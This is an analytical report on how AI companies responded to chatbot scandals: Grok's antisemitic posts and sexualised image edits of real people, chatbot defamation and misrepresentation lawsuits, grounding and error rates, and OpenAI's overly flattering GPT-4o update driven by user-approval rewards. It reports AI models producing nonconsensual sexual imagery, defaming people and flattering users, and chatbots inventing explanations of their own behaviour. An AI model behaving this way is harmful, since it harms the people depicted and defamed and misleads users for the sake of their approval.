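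xAI stopped Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July xAI apologised, said it had removed the outdated code responsible and rebuilt the system around it, and published Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an old instruction, which had led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, and not the model itself.

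Musk's own account was less reassuring. On the day of the apology, he wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the model before any instructions are added, and he expected the next one to do much better. The two accounts could both be true, since deleting a bad instruction could have ended the worst posts without removing the tendencies the model had acquired in training.

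xAI was soon adding instructions again. Its new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its answer. Asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks changes to such prompts, recorded xAI's remedy in mid-July, which was a new line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, of Musk or of xAI.

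These fixes were quick but did not reliably prevent further failures. In May 2025, after Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock. These measures did not stop the July update. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection, and French prosecutors added the remarks to an existing investigation of X.

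Embarrassment explains xAI's July fix to Grok better than regulatory pressure does. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on 9 July, but xAI had already suspended the chatbot's replies by then. xAI was also about to launch a new model, which gave it another reason to hurry.

It is hard to find a customer that xAI lost for good. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the company announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). The posts were not enough to stop the deal, but such contracts take months to arrange, so the signing is not evidence that officials had considered the posts and found them acceptable.

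The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the American government, came closer to turning xAI away. According to WIRED's reporting, summarised by Futurism, GSA leaders were still asking about Grok the week after the posts, which astonished their staff. Just before the agency was due to announce a partnership, staff were told to take Grok out of the offering. The official reason is unclear, though two employees blamed the posts. If they were right, the posts only delayed a deal, because on 25 September the agency announced an agreement that let federal bodies use Grok for $0.42 each until March 2027 (GSA (2025)). xAI earns almost nothing at that price, but it gains access to a very large customer.

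### Grok's sexualised images of real people

The second Grok scandal developed more slowly. According to Michigan Public (2026), the researcher Kolina Koltai noticed in May 2025 that Grok would answer requests on X such as "take off her clothes" with sexualised pictures of the person in a photograph. xAI did not stop this, and that summer it added a "spicy mode" for adult content to its separate Grok app.

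The practice of having Grok undress people in images spread across X at the end of December 2025. At its peak in early January 2026, this happened thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. It also notes reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, a year in which the chatbot reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the final quarter.

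X made its first change around 9 January, restricting image editing to paying subscribers. TechSpot found that this affected only requests made in public replies to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's website or by pressing on a picture in its app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers (DW). It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

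Governments had acted before either change:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| About 9 January | X limits some image editing to subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation; hours later X announces the wider restrictions |

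RTTNews reports Ofcom's deadline, and The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* reports that the wider restrictions came hours after California's announcement. On the same day, the British prime minister told Parliament he had been informed that X was acting to comply fully with British law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The block varied with each country's law. A company worried chiefly about its reputation would have had little reason to vary it, because a picture made legally in one country embarrasses the company everywhere. Legal pressure therefore explains the January changes better than publicity does, although the publicity led regulators to get involved.

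Grok continued to produce sexualized images after xAI restricted it. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a mid-January analysis in which most of the user-generated Grok content examined still showed nudity or sexual activity. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which nine reporters gave Grok photographs and asked for altered versions, often stating that the person had not consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43. The reporters designed their requests to resemble abuse, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but they show that the guardrail was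 weak. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images of celebrities were still available on Grok.

The official cases have moved slowly. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept its investigation open. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Ofcom concluded in February that xAI, unlike X, was outside its jurisdiction, and announced its own tests of Grok on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October and that Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proof of age, which X fixed immediately when told. The fault was unrelated to Grok, but it is a clearer example of a regulator obtaining a change than anything in January,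 because the public had not heard of the problem. The European Commission is also investigating. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under European law had mentioned Grok.

Commercial partners were again forgiving. xAI announced $20 billion of new investment on 6 January, while the images were spreading, and on 12 January the American defence secretary said that the Pentagon would add Grok to its internal AI service. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the value of his company, according to a report that Vergnolle cites. Nobody has proved this, but a company that sells itself as unrestrained can gain attention from a scandal that would only hurt Google.

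### Quick guardrails and slower repairs

| Episode | Trigger | First change | Company's explanation | Kind of change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 23–24 March 2016 | Within a day | Coordinated attack | Withdrawal | Yes |
| Bard advertisement | 8 February 2023 | None that was new | Need for rigorous testing | Testing already planned | Not applicable |
| Bing | 16 February 2023 | 17 February | Long chats confuse the model | Cap on turns | Loosened within days |
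| Chevrolet dealer | December 2023 | Within days | No detailed account | Withdrawal | Unclear |
| DPD | 18 January 2024 | Almost at once | Faulty update | Withdrawal of the AI part | Unclear |
| Gemini images | Week of 19 February 2024 | 22 February | Tuning went too far | Withdrawal, then a new model | Six months; some limits stayed |
| AI Overviews | Late May 2024 | By 30 May | Odd questions, satire and forum jokes | Limits on topics and sources | Apparently, but errors recurred |
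| Grok's posts | 8 July 2025 | The same evening | Outdated instruction | Pause and new instructions | Partly; new failures by November |
| Grok's images | Late December 2025 | About 9 January 2026 | Compliance with local law | Paywall, filter and country blocks | Only in part |

In these cases, embarrassment mostly led to guardrails and withdrawals, usually within a few days. These were the first response in every case except Bard, where Google made no new changes. This is partly because companies can do little else in a few days, so whether they did anything more afterwards is a better test of embarrassment's effect.

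Gemini is the clearest case of a scandal pushing a company beyond a quick fix. Google kept the image feature off until it had a new model, Imagen 3, and had tested it. Google was developing Imagen 3 anyway, so the scandal probably had more effect on the conditions for restoring the feature than on whether the model was built. Bing's simulated conversations are a weaker example because Microsoft had begun most of that work before anyone complained. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 is similar to the Gemini case, because both faults lay in training and could not be fixed by simply adding an instruction. Where a cap or a filter was enough to end the bad headlines, as with Bing and AI Overviews, the product stayed available and the company was under less pressure to go further.

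Musk's complaint about the foundation model suggests that Grok's fault also lay in training, but xAI restored Grok within days. How thoroughly a company fixes a chatbot depends on more than the technical problem. A second Gemini scandal would have damaged Google's reputation in search and with advertisers, while xAI had promised its users a less restricted chatbot and was still winning government contracts.

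How quickly a company responds may also depend on who is harmed. Most of the failures at Microsoft, Google and the two deployers embarrassed the company or offended its own users. The people Grok undressed in images were often not its customers, and xAI's response was the slowest of all, coming about eight months after Koltai's first warning. This is only one case, though, and Grok's antisemitic posts led to a pause within a day even though they also hurt outsiders. Grok had written some of those posts unprompted, whereas xAI could at first treat the images as something users had chosen to make.

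A company that fears embarrassment may act before any scandal occurs, so looking only at scandals understates the effect of reputation. In the Reuters test, chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the image requests that Grok accepted, and warned the reporters against making such pictures. None of the three companies had needed a scandal on the scale of Grok's before doing so. Laws against child abuse images and app store rules also gave them reason to refuse, but xAI faced the same laws and rules.

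## Air Canada, Google and liability for false chatbot statements

A company can also be sued over a chatbot's false answer if a customer spends money because of it or if it damages someone's reputation. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have ruled on such claims since 2024, first in a case against a deployer and then in cases against developers.

### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price, asked for a partial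 refund, and exchanged emails with the airline for months before bringing a small claim in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false statement as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had met these requirements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, its chatbot had contradicted its policy, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

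Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is the tribunal's, though news reports often attribute the theory to the airline. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one page of a site against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because Air Canada described the terms without producing them.

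The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal appears to have made two addition errors. The two tickets it lists cost C$1,640.36 together, not the C$1,630.36 it used, and its figures for the outward flight at the bereavement price add up to C$464.23, not C$474.23. Moffatt therefore received C$20 too little.

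The tribunal never learned what kind of software the chatbot was, although people often cite the case as a ruling on AI. An Air Canada spokesperson said in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, a National Magazine article for Canadian lawyers, that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The false answer may have been an outdated script. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, notes that courts had long held companies responsible for what their programmed machines do, and regrets that the tribunal heard nothing about how Air Canada had trained or tested the chatbot. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might win a similar case, and the decision does not bind other courts.

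The tribunal also did not have to consider whether the company that built the software was liable. Meghan Bridges, a litigator quoted in National Magazine, says the big unanswered question is whether a developer owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. A deployer that loses such a case may still recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it.

### Warnings in Walters v. OpenAI

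The first American ruling on a developer's liability arose from a 2023 exchange between ChatGPT and Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered guns. Riehl asked about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after repeated requests it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint made no such accusation. Riehl established this within an hour and a half and did not publish the claim.

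Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives three grounds for the ruling. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. It found no evidence of negligence, let alone of the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure like Walters has to prove. Walters had also admitted that the answer did him no harm.

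Warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds. Judge Tracie Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). She also gave weight to OpenAI's work on the model to reduce such errors. The company's expert testified that it led the industry in this, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. AEI (2025), an American think tank, argues that the ruling encourages developers both to warn users and to spend more on making their models accurate.

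That is plausible, but a warning costs almost nothing, while a developer has to repeat its work on accuracy for every new model. The judge also measured care against what others in the industry do, so a company has reason to keep up with its rivals but little reason to go far beyond them. Walters had argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent in itself. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been.

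Walters was an unusually weak claimant because the only person who read the chatbot's answer knew it was false. The court did not have to decide whether a company is liable when a reader believes a chatbot's false statement and a private person loses a job or a contract as a result.

### AI Overviews in Munich and Berlin

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, connected it with subscription traps, and advised readers on what to do. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the overview had mixed the publisher up with other businesses. One source the overview cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publisher.

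On 28 May the court granted the publisher and a subsidiary an injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court classed Google as the direct infringer, meaning the party whose own conduct did the damage (LG München I, 2026, official German text). *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated ordinary search engines as indirect infringers. Under that rule, a search company has to act only once someone has told it of an obvious violation.

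The court gave several reasons for the stricter treatment. The overview answered in its own words and under its own headings, and it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google controlled the software. The court also reasoned that search engines deserve special protection because the internet would be unusable without them, whereas people can use it without AI Overviews.

Google replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared such users to people who read only the front page of a magazine, whom a false headline harms even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to verify every link. This reasoning resembles the tribunal's in Moffatt and differs sharply from the Georgia court's. The facts also differed from those of the Georgia case, since ChatGPT had told Riehl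 that it could not read the document, while the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable.

The Munich judges did not decide whether Google has a duty to check an overview before anyone complains about it. They suggested that the duty might arise only after a complaint, but they did not have to settle this because the publishers had complained. They did say that the duty should not be limited to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anybody.

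The injunction is an interim order, and the publishers did not ask for damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google contested the ruling, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reported that the company announced an appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached the opposite outcome. In LG Berlin II (2026), it rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims against a Dublin-based search operator over AI-generated content about imitation scents. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the Berlin judges thought users understood such answers as summaries of other people's websites. The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws, but they rest on quite different assumptions about how readers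 understand AI answers.

### Starbuck and Wolf River Electric

Robby Starbuck, an American campaigner against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. He alleged that its chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist, and had offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

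Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone, because at this stage an American judge decides only whether the claim could succeed if the allegations were true. She applied ordinary defamation law and left the new questions for later. One of them is Starbuck's theory, based on the chatbot's own statements, that Google deliberately biased the model against him. She would not rule this out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Chatbots readily invent explanations of their own behaviour, so the theory may fail once that happens, but defending the case to that point will be expensive for Google.

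Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would give it the provable loss that Walters lacked. The two sides first disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and by the end of 2025 no court had decided whether Google was liable.

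None of these claimants had to be a customer of the developer to sue. Defamation law therefore makes companies pay for one kind of harm to non-customers that would hardly reduce sales, but only if the victim is named, finds the statement and can afford a lawyer.

### How grounding works

Riehl's two requests illustrate grounding. ChatGPT summarised the lawsuit correctly when it was given the text of the complaint, and made one up when it wasn't. A grounded system supplies the relevant text automatically. For example, a customer might ask an airline's chatbot, "My father died. Can I get the bereavement discount on the flight I took last week?"

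1. The software retrieves relevant text. It has already cut the airline's policy pages into short passages and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. One of them states that customers must request the fare before they travel.
2. It inserts that passage into the model's input, next to the question and an instruction to answer only from the supplied text.
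3. The model answers that the discount does not apply to a completed trip.
4. The system cites the passage by adding a link to the policy page.
5. A second program, often another language model, checks each claim in the answer against the passage. If it finds no support for a claim, it blocks the answer or passes the customer to a member of staff.

Each step can fail. The software may retrieve last year's policy, a partner airline's, or two pages that disagree. The model may overlook the word "before". The citation may lead to a real page that does not support the claim, which is the most misleading failure because the link makes the answer look reliable.

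In the Munich case, the system carried out the first four steps, though imperfectly. The software found real pages about real scams, but the model linked their contents to the wrong company. A working fifth step would have caught this error, because a simple search of the law firm's article would not have found the publisher's name. This check cannot help when the source itself is wrong, as with the joke about glue on pizza in 2024, because the answer matches the source.

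### Measured error rates

The failure rate of grounded answers depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a failure. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions, some with a false premise, to legal research tools that draw on databases of cases and statutes. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without grounding. Grounding reduced hallucinations, far more in one product than in the other, but neither came close to the freedom from hallucinations that some vendors had advertised. The tests date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

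Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found Google's overviews contained both wrong information and facts that the cited sources did not support. The AI company Oumi measured both problems for the New York Times, using 4,326 factual questions from a public test. It judged 85% of overviews correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, so users had more trouble checking answers against the linked pages even though the answers were more often correct. Google objected that the test did not resemble real searches, and Oumi graded the answers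 with AI, which adds its own errors.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. News is a hard subject because it changes daily and old articles stay online.

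An airline's chatbot should make fewer errors than Google's search AI because it draws on only a few hundred policy pages, none of them satire. But companies that deploy chatbots rarely publish error rates.

### What the lawsuits changed

Companies mostly adopted grounding before the lawsuits, which suggests that liability did not drive them to it. Researchers at Facebook and elsewhere described the method in 2020, calling it retrieval-augmented generation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot cited web pages from its launch in February 2023, a year before the Moffatt decision, and Google's AI Overviews drew on web pages from the start.

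Usefulness explains this better. A general model does not know an airline's current baggage fees, and nobody would retrain it each time a fee changed. A deployer with no fear of lawsuits would still want grounding, because a chatbot that cannot answer questions saves no staff time. Liability might explain the fifth step, the check, since that step slows the answer down and mostly prevents errors that the customer would not have noticed at once.

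Lawyers who commented on Moffatt also put other measures ahead of grounding. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the Canadian law firm McMillan, advised companies to consider a simple rule-based chatbot, add disclaimers and test carefully before launch, but warned that disclaimers might not fully protect them. It also suggested settling such disputes out of court, because a claim worth C$812 had made international news. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects courts to look first to the business that uses the technology for liability, which gives deployers more reason than developers to follow such advice.

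The advice changed after Munich. Grünecker recommends that companies trace answers to their sources, guard against unsupported claims, and investigate and correct answers that people complain about. This comes much closer to a demand for the fifth step, but it is only advice, and law firms have an incentive to make a new risk sound pressing.

Deployers have seldom named liability as their reason for a change. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the misleading answer so that it could update the chatbot. A customer's complaint therefore prompted any correction that followed. Just after the ruling, the technology site Ars Technica could find no chatbot on the airline's website. The timing suggests that Air Canada withdrew the chatbot because of the case or its publicity, but the airline gave no explanation.

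Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had a similar accident in April 2025, when its support chatbot told customers about a nonexistent restriction on logging in from several devices. Some cancelled their subscriptions. Although nobody had sued, a co-founder apologised publicly and said the company would now label AI replies to support emails, which is a kind of disclaimer. At Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of replacing hundreds of support workers with AI, the chief executive said in May 2025 that customers must always be able to reach a human, citing quality and the brand. Both companies were worried about losing customers.

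Moffatt's award also shows that a single customer's claim gives a company little financial reason to make its chatbot safer. If adding a reliable check to a chatbot cost C$50,000, an airline would have to avoid about 62 such awards to recover the money, and most misled customers never file a claim. Defamation claims involve larger sums, and Wolf River is asking for many millions of dollars. A disclaimer costs so little that even a small risk justifies it, but here too the practice came first. OpenAI had warned users about false answers since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, months before Walters sued, and the Georgia court counted those warnings in its favor.

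Meta came closest among developers to crediting a lawsuit with a change. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made great progress on accuracy since they began talking. They gave no measurements, and the Trump administration was pressing AI companies about political bias at the same time.

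In the Munich dispute, Google's overviews changed visibly before the court ruled. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text and argued that an injunction was no longer needed. The judges disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise and the same software could produce the old statements again.

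## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the pull of engagement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had scored well on OpenAI's measures of whether customers liked a new version, and those measures contributed to the problem. Customers who lose money because of a chatbot's false answer have reason to complain, but a customer whose chatbot calls a bad business plan brilliant may press the thumbs-up button and come back the next day.

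### A new reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company normally updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then trains it to give answers that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

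The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

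OpenAI gave no scores or weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer gets 8 out of 10 from the primary signal and 3 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If w is the weight of user approval, then:

total score = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

| Weight of user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
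|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| 15% | 7.25 | 6.45 |
| 30% | 6.50 | 6.90 |

The flattering answer outranks the candid one once the weight passes 25%. Suppose the thumbs data add 15% and another change that favours the same answers adds 15% more. A team that tested either change alone would still see the candid answer score higher, but training with both would push the model towards flattery.

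OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes this training and the competition that made OpenAI value such data. According to the report, early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did very well on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, and a person who worked on the model said they produced a "wow" bump in daily use. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

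### The release and the rollback

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and asks experienced staff to spend time with the model. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The April update did well in the automated tests and the A/B test, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. The company released the update because users had liked it.

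*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder and says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. By either account, the company had a warning and went with the A/B test results, which Willison called the biggest miss of the affair.

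The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of both. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly posted examples of the model's absurd praise. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

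The rollback did not fully remove the problem, because OpenAI returned to its late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public had objected to the most extreme version, so a milder one was enough to end the immediate embarrassment.

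In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts, and let more users test models before release. In the second post, on 2 May, it made firmer commitments about testing. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates.

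### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in an expanded version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 people. Before the experiments, they compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of cases from an online forum whose members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

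In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not endorse their actions. The sycophantic chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. In this experiment and one of the others, participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more.

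These differences are modest, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can profit from a small rise in return visits. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of them. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite objective advice.

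More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default version. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people got help with emails from one of them. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected.

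Naveed and Fain's results suggest that a developer has little to gain by making an agreeable model more flattering, but may lose users' approval by making it candid. People rated the objective version lower even though the final emails were of similar quality whichever version they used.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman restored the old model for paying users and said OpenAI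 would watch how many people used it.

Complaints from attached subscribers led OpenAI to change its decision in about a day, whereas the April complaints about too much flattery took several days to produce a rollback.

OpenAI kept GPT-5 as its default, but in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The company told the Journal that it now balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. Commercial pressure to increase engagement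 had therefore returned within eight months of the rollback, though OpenAI had more safeguards against it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, and that its newer models offered more warmth and a choice of tones. The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over conversations with the model, which gave it another reason to end access.

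Some users tried to build copies using the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available there. The campaign was still active in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* reported that OpenAI planned to stop serving the oldest version through the API on 23 October. One campaigner asked the company to publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves.

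### Advertising and companions

Advertising strengthens a company's incentive to keep people talking. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether she has 10 conversations a week or 11, unless the extra one makes her less likely to cancel. If each conversation carries one advertisement, the eleventh gives the company 10% more advertising space to sell. Advertisers may not want their brands to appear beside disturbing conversations, but they have no obvious reason to object to flattering ones.

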